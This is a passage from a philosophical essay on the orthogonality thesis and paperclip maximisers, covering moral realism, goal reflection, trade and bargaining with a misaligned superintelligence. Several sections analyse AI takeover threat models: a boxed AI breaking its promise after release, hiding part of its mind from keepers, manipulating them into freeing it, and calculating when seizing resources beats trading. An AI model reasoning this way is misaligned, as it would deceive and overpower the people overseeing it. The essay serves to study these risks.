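2. Agony is disturbing by its nature, so nobody can know what it is like and be indifferent to it.
3. An agent that was disturbed by agony, and weighed preferences impartially, would not cause agony in order to make paperclips.
4. So a superintelligence that knew all the facts would not turn people into paperclips.

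Pearce accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence might convert cows and humans into paperclips without any insight into what this was like for them. His claim is about what he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence, which would understand experiences from the inside as well as it understood physics.

Yudkowsky replied by describing how to build a maximiser. The machine has an accurate model of which actions lead to which states of the world. It calculates how many paperclips to expect from each action, takes the action with the highest number, and judges changes to its own design in the same way. None of this requires it to feel pleasure or pain. Anyone who says such a machine is impossible must show that a superintelligence could not work out how many paperclips each action would lead to. If it can, a builder can connect the answer to whatever controls the machine's actions.

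Yudkowsky and Pearce mean different things by "understand". Yudkowsky thinks that knowing about the world means narrowing down the ways it could be, so a machine that could predict everything people do and say about pain would have nothing left to understand. Pearce calls this mere modelling and prediction. He says someone could describe the mechanics of a bat's echolocation perfectly and still not know what it is like to perceive the world that way.

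Yudkowsky and Pearce also differ over what "rational" means. Yudkowsky means instrumental rationality, whereas Pearce also requires impartiality between preferences. Suppose Jane's wish for a burger has a strength of 1 and the cow's wish to live a strength of 100 (invented figures). The burger has a utility of 1 if Jane's utility function counts only her own wishes, and −99 if it also counts the cow's. She could maximise expected utility with either function. Pearce writes that the issue is which preferences to include in a utility function. That is a question about terminal values, so his standard belongs to substantive rationality, and a follower of Hume would reject it.

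Pearce would reply that Jane's values rest on a factual error, the illusion that she is special. But Jane may know that she is one creature among billions and still care most about her lunch. The charge fits a paperclip maximiser even less well, because the maximiser gives itself no special importance and would melt itself down if that led to more paperclips. It is impartial in a sense, since it gives no weight to anyone's suffering, including any of its own. To criticise it, Pearce needs the further premise that suffering matters.

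Pearce and Yudkowsky would still have some disagreement if they agreed on their terms. Pearce's second premise, that nobody can know agony from the inside and be indifferent to it, is a substantial claim about minds. Yudkowsky answered that if understanding a motive meant being moved by it, nobody could understand a conscious paperclip maximiser without wanting to make paperclips above all else. Pearce replied that he had no clear idea what feeling would make paperclips seem valuable, whereas no one enjoys uncontrollable panic. He is right that we have better evidence for agony than for a feeling that makes paperclips appealing, but Yudkowsky's machine makes paperclips without feeling anything about them.

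There are also people who seem to understand suffering and cause it anyway. Pearce says that anyone who enjoys another creature's panic misunderstands it. He compares such a person to someone whose brain has been stimulated with electrodes so that everything seems funny, even their own child drowning. That may be true of sadists, but it is less plausible of a soldier who has been tortured and later orders the torture of a prisoner, without enjoyment, to win a war. If Pearce says that this soldier's understanding must also be incomplete, then no example could count against the premise.

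Even if full understanding always gives an agent some motive to prevent agony, a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh it. The understanding might also exist in a part of the agent that doesn't control its actions. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if a maximiser simulated people in enough detail to predict them, the simulations might really suffer. They would know what agony feels like, but would have no control over what the maximiser did.

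A maximiser would have a reason to avoid knowledge that might change its goal. Some participants doubted that it could avoid such knowledge, because nobody knows in advance how a discovery will change them. But it could first give the experience to a copy of itself that had no access to the factories, and see whether the copy still wanted paperclips.

Pearce's argument does not apply to Jupiter, where there is no one to suffer, so an agent that fully understood agony could still convert the planet into paperclips.

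### Whether it would discover moral truths

Moral realists can make a broader argument, which would also apply to Jupiter. If there are truths about what is worth doing, a mind that reasoned well about everything else should find them, as it would find the truths of mathematics. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values. A maximiser might need to know moral philosophy thoroughly just to deceive people, and on this view it would be surprising if it never used that knowledge to question its own aim.

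Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this argument needs three claims: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will be moved to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each had a probability of one half and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight.

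The comparison with mathematics gives limited support to the claim that any intelligent agent could learn moral truths. A maximiser that got its calculus wrong would build worse factories, so it has a reason to correct the mistake. A mistaken belief that paperclips are good in themselves would not reduce the number of paperclips it makes. Realists can answer that much of mathematics is useless for building factories too, and that a mind able to reason about infinite sets should be able to reason about value. But someone who makes a mistake in a proof contradicts axioms that they accept, and others can show them where, while the maximiser's values need not contain any contradiction. A realist such as Chappell can therefore hold that we know some moral truths without expecting every intelligent mind to reach them.

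The claim about motivation is even more doubtful. Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at the board game Go, and learns that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments. It could accept this as a fact and carry on, because it cares only about Go. Even if the commandments were objectively true, that would change the machine's behaviour only if knowledge of objective morality motivated every agent that had it. *Against Coercion* itself observes that people can break moral laws, though not physical ones. A supporter of the claim may reply that people break them through weakness of will, which a perfect reasoner would not have. But the maximiser doesn't have it either, since it does exactly what it most wants to do.

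Parfit's Tuesday-indifferent man supports the opponents of the realist argument more than its defenders. He already has all the relevant information, so if he is irrational, giving him more would not help. Some people still cite him in support of the realist argument. They say that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week does not matter, so a superintelligence would see that paperclips do not matter.

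Supporters can reply that real intelligence includes responding to reasons as well as knowing facts and finding ways to achieve goals. By definition, a superintelligence would then give up a senseless aim, but a machine that could outplan everyone on Earth might not be intelligent in that sense.

The orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral beliefs, so a maximiser might discover that making paperclips is wrong and keep making them. A moral realist can therefore accept the thesis, as one did in the discussion under *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong post in which Cannon invited criticism of his paper with Müller.

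If the Tall Order were true, the maximiser would probably give up paperclips, but what it did next would depend on the moral truth. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence that acted on this would have reason to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would replace us. Pearce accepts that his full-spectrum superintelligence might do something similar.

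### Whether "intelligence" has changed its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk only seems valid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They state the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
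3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that "superintelligent" in the first premise refers to general intelligence, describing a mind like ours but much better in virtually every area of interest. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They accept both premises on these readings, but the conclusion then does not follow. They therefore try using a single meaning throughout.

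If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the second becomes implausible. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth a lifetime and take up something else. A mind better than ours in every area should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. Chess and Go programs already play better than any human, but they don't threaten humanity because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to look at its task within a wider frame and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why a program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning"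 could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general keeps reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But winning the war remains the general's goal throughout, so she revises only an instrumental goal. A paperclip maximiser could do the same by abandoning a factory on Earth to gain control of Jupiter. No defender of the maximiser denies that it could revise its instrumental goals.

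Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a general intelligence might fail to change its goals through reflection, and Häggström goes through them in his reply:

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that humans can.
- It might be able to reflect but never do so. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is part of pursuing a final goal. How often it would think about the final goal itself is an open question, and may depend on its design.
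- It might reflect on its final goal but never revise it. Häggström thinks this is nearly right.
- It might revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rejects this too, because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only current standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so it will reject the alternative even after considering it fully. Häggström allows exceptions in which another agent makes switching goals the better way to get paperclips, for instance by a threat or a payment.

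The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an agent that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted this answer is partly circular. It depends on a mind being able to have paperclips as a stable final goal, which no sufficiently intelligent mind could if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

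Müller and Cannon's own account of human reflection supports Häggström's reply, so the reply does not have to rest on a definition. They say that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another and they have to decide which is more important. A banker who gives up her career for her children already cared about them. A commenter under Cannon's post made a similar point about someone whose parents raised him to make paperclips. If he stopped when he left home, this would suggest that he had made them to please his parents, not that he had dropped a terminal value. Cannon's side replied that it had no theory of how goals relate to one another. If human goals change mainly because people have several, we should not expect an agent with only one goal to change it.

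Häggström also explains why the Go program seems unable to think some thoughts. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Similarly, it could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, and the killings would not affect those, the claim is false and the program will reject it.

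This is a weak answer to Müller and Cannon, who explained on LessWrong that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense of more pleasure and less pain. In that sense, killing everyone may well have negative utility. Häggström's answer about the Ten Commandments works better here. The program could conclude that killing humans would reduce the world's pleasure and still not care. Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to imply that such a program could not consider the matter. Another commenter replied that the thesis allows an agent to consider any claim, and implies only that the claim need not motivate it.

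Müller and Cannon call this possibility moral insight without moral motivation. They do not rule it out, but think that anyone who relies on it should argue for it. That is a fair demand if the agent is supposed to be very like a human. Yudkowsky's description of a machine that acts on a calculation of expected paperclips partly meets it. One commenter offered AIXI-tl, the computable version of Hutter's ideal agent, as proof that an agent can have unlimited skill and a fixed goal. Another answered that AIXI-tl cannot reason about its goals at all. It therefore shows that a powerful planner need not reflect on its goals, but it does not show what would happen to a planner that did.

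Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. Almost any goal can be an end point if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas the only end point is whatever morality requires if the Tall Order is right. A third possibility is that there might be a moderate number of end points, with reflection leading each agent to one of them. Maximising paperclips would be an end point for any agent that judged changes of goal by how many paperclips would result.

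### Whether a vague goal leads to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen looks for ways the goal itself might push the machine towards ethics. He begins by asking what counts as a paperclip. Do staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use, or clips in a computer simulation? What about ordinary clips that nobody will ever use, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips? Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to work out part of its final goal for itself.

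It seems impossible for a machine to revise its final goal by reasoning, because of a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine adjusts its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some deeper standard, and that standard was its final goal all along. If it adjusts the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. A goal that both required and prohibited clips shorter than 20 nanometres would be incoherent, and the machine would have to resolve the conflict using its other goals and beliefs. He thinks people do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and work out what they really want.

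The rest of his argument extends coherence from one agent to many:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out, so its goals must fit with theirs.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a different machine that inherits its goals.
3. The same holds in the other direction. The maximiser inherited its goal from its human designers, so it should make its goal fit with what they wanted.
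4. The designers' goals are connected with other people's in the same way, so it should look for a set of goals that fits with everyone's.
5. Reasoning of that kind, about all creatures' goals together, is ethical reasoning.

By the third step, the maximiser would have learned that its designers wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and it would aim to make useful ones. Henson had suggested something similar in 2004.

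The third step is the weakest. A maximiser has a reason to make sure that its successors share its goal, because they will then make more paperclips, but it has no such reason to do what its predecessors wanted, since that does not add to the number of paperclips. Its predecessors' intentions are useful evidence if it is unsure what "paperclip" means, but learning what someone meant by a word does not commit anyone to that person's purposes. A machine whose goal was to do what its designers had in mind would not be a paperclip maximiser.

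Coherence alone does not fill this gap, and Petersen accepts that Korsgaard's attempt to derive ethics from agency is controversial. He therefore relies on the claim that there are no sharp lines between agents. But a maximiser could accept that claim, regard itself, its copies and its designers as parts of one loose collection, and still care only about how many paperclips the collection produced.

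Petersen also concedes that his argument may not apply to a simple goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips of an exactly specified alloy, shape and range of sizes, with a tolerance for each. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives some reasons to doubt that it could, though only as possibilities. Perhaps a goal gets part of its content from the means an agent uses to pursue it, so that an agent with a vast range of means could not have a simple goal. Or a revolution in the agent's understanding of physics might force it to rethink what its goal referred to. Overall, he gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

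Suppose a paperclip is defined as a piece of steel wire one millimetre thick, with three bends, between three and four centimetres long. This definition excludes staples, microscopic clips and simulated ones, and includes clips that nobody will ever use, but it leaves some questions open. If the machine straightens a clip and bends it again, has it made one paperclip or two? The answer matters to an agent that counts every paperclip that ever exists, because it might do better to bend the same wire for ever than to look for more steel. Whichever answer it chose, its goal would still be about bent wire, so reasoning about the question would give it no reason to care about people.

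The argument is stronger for a machine whose makers tell it in ordinary English to produce paperclips, because it must work out what they meant. It could reasonably conclude that paperclips have to be useful, and it would then have no reason to make more than people could use. A machine with the exact specification would convert even Jupiter into paperclips if it could find a way to make the steel.

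## How trade changes what it is rational to do

An agent that cares nothing for paperclips can have good reason to turn a planet into them if someone pays it enough. Suppose a woman owns Jupiter. The intact planet is worth 10 to her, a converted one is worth nothing in itself, and a paperclip maximiser offers her something she values at 15 for converting it. If she is sure that the maximiser will pay, she should accept. If she thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that it will, converting Jupiter has an expected utility of 0.6 × 15 = 9, which is less than 10, so she should refuse.

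The offer changes the likely results of converting Jupiter, but not her utility function, which still has no term for paperclips. Paperclips now have instrumental value for her, as car keys do for someone driving to buy chocolate. If the maximiser goes bankrupt, paperclips become worthless to her again. The alien who pays a million dollars for each clip affects its human workers in the same way.

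Trade can also change what a maximiser should do. It would build hospitals, or leave a planet alone, if that brought it more clips than the alternatives. So whether it would be rational to turn Jupiter into paperclips depends on what the agent has been offered, as well as what it wants and believes. Someone who finds paperclips absurd might rationally do it in exchange for something they want, while an agent that wants only paperclips might rationally leave Jupiter alone in exchange for more clips.

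Hume's followers and Parfit can agree about this. On Parfit's view, the owner has a reason to make the clips if what she gets in return is worth having. He objects that the maximiser wants clips for their own sake, and no payment affects that objection.

### Mercury and Jupiter

Suppose humans own Mercury and a paperclip maximiser owns Jupiter. Each planet can yield either paperclips or human goods, such as homes and energy. Mercury is mostly iron, which suits paperclips, while Jupiter's hydrogen would be more useful as fuel. The yields in the table are invented.

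| Planet | Units of paperclips | Units of human goods |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 8 | 2 |
| Jupiter | 3 | 9 |

If each side uses its own planet, the humans get 2 units of goods and the maximiser gets 3 units of clips. If they swap planets, the humans get 9 and the maximiser gets 8, so the humans gain 7 units of goods and the maximiser gains 5 units of clips. Economists call these improvements, each measured by the party's own values, gains from trade. We can't add the two gains together, because the two sides have no common measure of value.

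A maximiser that refused the swap and converted Jupiter would get 3 units of clips instead of the 8 it could have had, so turning Jupiter into paperclips would be irrational by its own standard. The two sides could also keep their planets and trade what they made. The humans would then turn Mercury into paperclips and the maximiser would turn Jupiter into homes, without either side changing its terminal values.

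The example leaves open how much of Jupiter the humans would get for Mercury. If the planets are divisible, the humans should accept anything more than two-ninths of Jupiter, since two-ninths would yield the 2 units of goods they are giving up. The maximiser would hand over all of Jupiter if it had to. If it gave up only two-ninths, it would finish with about 10.3 units of clips. Where they settle within this range depends on how well each side bargains and what else it could do.

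Both sides gain because the planets are suited to different uses. That would change if technology improved until every kilogram of matter could make either one unit of clips or one unit of human goods. If the humans then gave the maximiser x kilograms and received y, they would gain y − x units and the maximiser would gain x − y, so no exchange of matter could benefit both. An agent that could easily fuse hydrogen into iron would be close to this position.

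Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, uses similar reasoning on a larger scale. Some people hope that humans who control one universe could fill half of it with paperclips in return for a maximiser filling half of another universe with happy lives. Soares replies that the humans could get just as many happy lives by filling that half of their own universe with them instead of paperclips.

Even if matter serves both uses equally well, the two sides may gain by sharing a risk. Suppose each has an even chance of getting everything or nothing. The maximiser values a share x of the resources at x, while the humans have diminishing returns and value it at √x. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 0.5. They could agree that the humans will hand over 30 per cent if they win and the maximiser 25 per cent if it wins. The humans' expected utility rises to 0.5 × √0.7 + 0.5 × √0.25, or about 0.67,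 and the maximiser's to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.525. But the winner would have to give resources to a loser who could no longer do anything in return.

### Clippy's contract with Kevin

Members of LessWrong acted out a bargain of this kind in about 2010 and 2011. Clippy, a forum character who posted as a paperclip maximiser, agreed to pay about $50,000 over two years, which would go to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. In return, a member called Kevin would make 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips, roughly a sixty-thousandth of the Earth's mass, in about 50 years.

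Clippy reportedly paid the first $1,000. It wrote that this was almost all its money and that it had earned it from contract jobs on the internet. Kevin suggested that it learn to program in Python so that it could earn $100 an hour, and Clippy welcomed the idea. In the story, the dollars, the jobs and the programming lessons all have instrumental value to an agent that wants only paperclips. By Clippy's account, the early payment would reduce its debt to $48,677.50. The $1,000 counted as $1,322.50, the amount it would grow to in two years at 15 per cent interest.

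Suppose Clippy valued every clip equally and could buy paperclips elsewhere for $10 a kilogram. Its $50,000 would get it 5,000 kilograms, so Kevin's promise would be the better buy if it had more than a 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of coming true. An agent like this is an easy target for fraud, because a swindler can make up for being implausible by promising more clips. To protect itself, it would have to become more sceptical as the promises grew.

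Clippy then offered to pay $2,000 within a month in exchange for 6 × 10²⁶ kilograms of paperclips within 20 years. That mass is about a third of Jupiter's, and the deal required 150 million times as many paperclips per dollar as the first contract. Kevin refused. Another member accepted, saying that technology would advance enormously in 20 years, but withdrew after Kevin objected that a commitment means something only if the person can realistically keep it, and that this member was bargaining with the future resources of all humanity.

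Forum members never established who was behind Clippy. One suspected the Institute itself, in which case it had paid itself and the donation was a publicity stunt. Another suspected Kevin, because he had confirmed the payment and told others to let him negotiate. Kevin conceded that there was some reason to think so, and joked that he would stop denying it to enjoy the status of a large donor. Someone else compared the dollars to the imaginary gold pieces in Dungeons & Dragons, though others recalled that people at the Institute had confirmed the payment. Since a human almost certainly wrote Clippy's messages, the episode is no evidence of how a real maximiser would behave, but it does show the reasons people gave for dealing with one.

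Kevin at first thought it ridiculous to play along with Clippy, an agent that would prefer to turn everyone into paperclips. He said he would change his mind if Clippy paid him $50,000, and after the first $1,000 he said he had changed it. He reasoned that paperclip maximisers must be extremely rare, so Clippy would be one of the most successful ever to exist if Kevin delivered the clips. He also expected humans to be far more powerful than Clippy in 50 years. This makes the deal safer for humans but worse for Clippy, which would have no way to force Kevin to deliver.

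A contract like this is rational only if each side prefers the exchange to no deal and thinks the other is likely enough to perform. To secure performance, at least among humans, Clippy proposed that people register the rules of cooperation they promised to follow, and that it punish anyone who broke them. Nobody could win it over with flattery or status, since it had no interest in its place in human society. Its fee would be enough money to pay Kevin for the 10²⁰ kilograms of clips. An obvious weakness is that anyone with enough paperclips could bribe it. When members asked why they should believe that Clippy wouldn't turn them into paperclips, it answered only that they were not racist enough to think otherwise.

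### A single choice with no contract

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a meeting between humans and a paperclip maximiser where neither side can make a contract. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with the maximiser, which comes from another dimension and could use it to make paperclips. Each side gets one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance. The two have never met and will never meet again. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot win its cooperation with clips made in ours.

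Cooperating means leaving the extra share alone, and defecting means seizing it. The table shows the lives saved and the paperclips gained.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, humans save a billion more lives by defecting, and the maximiser gets one more clip. If both defect for this reason, they get a billion lives saved and one clip, though both would prefer two billion lives saved and two clips.

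The usual version of the prisoner's dilemma is about two criminals, each deciding whether to testify against the other. Yudkowsky thinks this version misleads people because they can't help caring about the other prisoner. A commenter who taught game theory replied that the payoffs already include everything the players care about, but admitted that students seldom take this in. Another worked out that the dilemma cannot arise if each player weighs the other's payoff equally with their own, since both would then rank the outcomes identically. Readers really do want to defect when the other player is a maximiser that feels neither pleasure nor pain and has two or three paperclips at stake.

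Whether they should defect depends on how their choice relates to the maximiser's. Let p be the probability that the maximiser cooperates if the humans cooperate, and q the probability that it cooperates if they defect. If utility is the number of lives saved, in billions, then

EU(cooperate) = 2p

EU(defect) = 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

so the humans should cooperate if p exceeds q by more than 0.5. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, for example, cooperating saves 1.8 billion lives on average and defecting saves 1.4 billion.

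Decision theories differ over how to understand p and q. In causal decision theory, only the effects of an action matter. The humans' choice does not affect the maximiser's, so p equals q and the humans should defect. In evidential decision theory, an agent's own choice is evidence of what others will do, so the humans should cooperate if that evidence is strong enough. Soares and Yudkowsky favour functional decision theory, in which an agent compares what would follow from each answer its way of deciding could give. On this theory, p and q differ if the maximiser runs the same reasoning as the humans, or predicts their choice and responds to it. An agent following this theory would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and would ordinarily defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

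Hofstadter (1985) was also dissatisfied with the argument for defecting, and asked twenty friends to play a one-round game in which each chose a single letter to play against the other nineteen. Superrationality, the idea associated with his work, is that players who know they reason alike should expect to choose alike, and should therefore make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared such players to identical computers a light year apart. If one computes that a number is prime, it can conclude that the other will get the same result, though neither affects the other.

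But the humans in the story have little reason to think that the maximiser reasons as they do. It can be very good at planning without being a copy of them, and a slight similarity would not make the gap between p and q larger than 0.5. Unless they learned more about it, they should probably defect. Yudkowsky leaves the question open. When a reader thought he was advising them to defect and agreed, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said he would defect.

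Another reader suggested putting a bomb on each side's share of the substance and giving the other side the remote control. This would deter defection, but it changes the payoffs and so avoids the dilemma. In the original game, two agents with the same terminal values and information might still choose differently because they follow different decision theories. What is rational for an agent therefore depends on which decision theory is correct, as well as on its values and beliefs.

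### Keeping a promise after release

In Yudkowsky's dilemma, neither side knows what the other has chosen. A bargain in which one side acts first has a further problem, because the other side can take the benefit and then refuse to do its part. Soares imagines that people have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offer to release it if it leaves them half the universe. It can make no clips inside the box, so getting the other half would be a great improvement. But once it is free, it can break the agreement and take the whole universe.

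A maximiser that followed causal decision theory would break its promise unless it had found some way to bind itself beforehand. It would already have been released, so keeping the promise would halve its clips and gain it nothing. A maximiser that followed functional decision theory might keep its promise, but only if the humans' decision to release it had depended on whether it would. Let r be the probability that they release a maximiser that will keep its promise, and t the probability that they release one that will betray them. If the whole universe is worth 1, keeping the promise has an expected value of 0.5r and betrayal has an expected value of t, so keeping the promise is better only if r is more than twice t.

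Suppose the humans look over the machine's program, don't fully understand it, and guess that it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word. They expect a quarter of the universe on average, think this is better than they would get from the next dangerous machine someone builds, and let it out. They would, for the same reason, have released a treacherous machine that looked the same. So r equals t, and the maximiser gets twice as many clips by betraying them.

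To do better, people would have to understand the machine well enough to tell whether it would keep its side of the trade. An honest maximiser would want to help them, but a treacherous one would have an even stronger incentive to seem honest. It might leave part of its mind too obscure for people to follow but clear enough for a more intelligent trading partner. It could then cooperate with that partner and cheat the humans. People would also need to specify what they wanted done with their half of the universe, precisely enough for the machine to act on it.

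Soares thinks that anyone who could do all this could instead build a machine that wanted to help them, and would not need a bargain. He also expects that a real superintelligence would simply manipulate its keepers into releasing it. One reader objected that checking part of a program may be easier than writing a whole one, just as checking a proof is often easier than finding one. Another said the machine could promise to learn later what people value, since the hard part is getting it to care about human values, not to understand them.

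A promise to reward the maximiser after it has been generous also fails if the reward comes out of what it gave. Suppose the maximiser gives humans half the universe, and they promise to give back 1 per cent of the universe. It would then have 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything.

Much of the dispute in the comments was about smaller shares of the universe. If the maximiser has promised people a share s, it should keep its promise when r(1 − s) is greater than t. For a share of one millionth, r only has to exceed t by about one part in a million. One critic argued that misaligned AIs are fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want, and that Soares had mostly answered a claim about half the universe. The critic added that such an AI might still kill a great many people while taking power.

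Soares anticipates this objection and replies that even one star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, would make a lot of paperclips. He thinks a superintelligence that studied its keepers could become confident enough that they had been unable to tell whether it would keep its promise. To be confident enough to keep a single star system, the machine would need to put its chance of being wrong at about 10⁻²⁴, roughly the chance that 80 fair coins all land heads. It would also have to rule out mistakes in its own reasoning to the same degree. His argument is therefore much stronger when the machine has promised half the universe than when it has promised a tiny share.

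Soares allows that a maximiser might scan human brains before destroying them, in case it later met aliens who would give it paperclips for the scans. People would then have instrumental value to the maximiser, although he points out that the aliens would be acting out of charity and that humans would have had no part in the bargain.

Some readers hoped that humans in other branches of a quantum universe, where people had kept control of their machines, would offer resources in trade. Soares doubts that this would achieve much, because those humans would not know whether the machine that destroyed the others had the goal of making paperclips or gold obelisks, and would have to divide their offers among many possible goals. Another reader said that a tiny fraction of the available resources would nearly satisfy her preferences, and that she would gladly accept a small but certain utopia over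 a slim chance of a vast one. Such insurance could be very valuable to someone like her, but only if the winners in each branch could count on the winners in the others to keep the agreement.

### When one side can take what it wants

A reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica was a real example of such a dilemma. Some of the people there reportedly asked whether the Spanish ate gold, because they could not understand why else anyone would kill for it. Another reader answered that in a sense they did, as we "eat" banknotes. Gold had instrumental value to the Spanish, but they still took it instead of buying it when its owners were too weak to stop them.

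The Mercury and Jupiter example assumed each side's ownership was secure. If the maximiser seized Mercury and kept Jupiter, it would have 11 units of clips, compared with 8 from the swap. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, it should attack when its chance of success is above 8/11, or about 73 per cent, and trade when its chance is lower. The humans could make peace more attractive by asking for less. If they accepted only two-ninths of Jupiter, the maximiser would need a chance of about 94 per cent before an attack was worthwhile, but the humans would be no better off than without trade.

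*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical AI that wants paperclips and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people must offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. It might not believe such a large promise, and if it did receive that share, it might use it to seize the rest.

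The price is very different for an AI whose utility from w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility can never exceed 1, so an attempt at takeover with an even chance of success has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise. It should accept x dollars instead of attempting a takeover if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, and $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a continuing wage of about ten cents a day. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.000001, the price would be about $3.94 million.

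Both AIs may have the same terminal value, like the two maximisers that chose different plans for Jupiter, but differ in how quickly the value of further clips levels off. A maximiser that values every clip equally would want half the universe in return for peace, while one for which the value levels off quickly would accept a few hundred dollars. Forethought proposes training AIs to be the second kind, in case they turn out to want something that nobody intended. But an AI trained to be too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty of success rather than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394.

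The method fails if the AI is too strong. If it had a 60 per cent chance of taking over and a 51 per cent chance of getting paid, no sum would be enough, because the expected utility of payment can't exceed 0.51. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends making deals with AIs before they become that confident of taking over.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers AIs that humans may be unable to resist. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips from zinc that humans own. He first assumes that humans can punish it, then weakens their position.

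| Humans' position | What the AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing theft costs them less than putting up with it |
| They can't punish it, but can flee to a rival AI | Takes a modest share | The AI is patient enough |
| They can't flee, but it will want their zinc in future | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
| It has only one chance to take from them, but they can refuse to produce a surplus | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough |

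In the two middle cases the AI never trades, since skimming or taxing gets it more than paying would. It holds back because taking everything now would leave it with less to take later. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by taxing. If it multiplies the value of each successive year by δ, which is between 0 and 1, the two policies are worth

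Taking everything: S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing: T / (1 − δ)

For example, suppose S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40. An AI with a δ of 0.9 should tax, because taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. An impatient AI with a δ of 0.5 should take everything, because that is worth 110 and taxing is worth only 80. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could live for a very long time.

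For the last case, he adapts a model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so if people make only what they need for themselves, a patient AI that wants more must pay them in advance. This assumes that the AI couldn't threaten them into working, and that it would rather leave them alone than take the little they have.

Thompson's results also depend on the AI continuing to need people. He argues that humans would have a comparative advantage in routine work, meaning that they would give up less by doing it than a superintelligence would, because its time would be worth more elsewhere. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain by trading what they own, but not why the stronger should let the weaker go on owning it. A patient AI has reason to leave people their property only while they produce more for it than whatever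 could replace them. If it could replace them with machines that used their land and materials to produce 60 units a year, s in the formula would be 60, and taking everything would be better than taxing however patient the AI was. With a δ of 0.9, taking everything would be worth 640 and taxing would be worth 400.

Others argue that, under a system of law, a maximiser could take a job and buy paperclips with its wages, and that AIs would respect human property because each of them would one day be obsolete and want protection from its successors. This is plausible if there are many AIs and none can defeat the rest, but a maximiser that expected to stay the strongest for ever would not need such protection.

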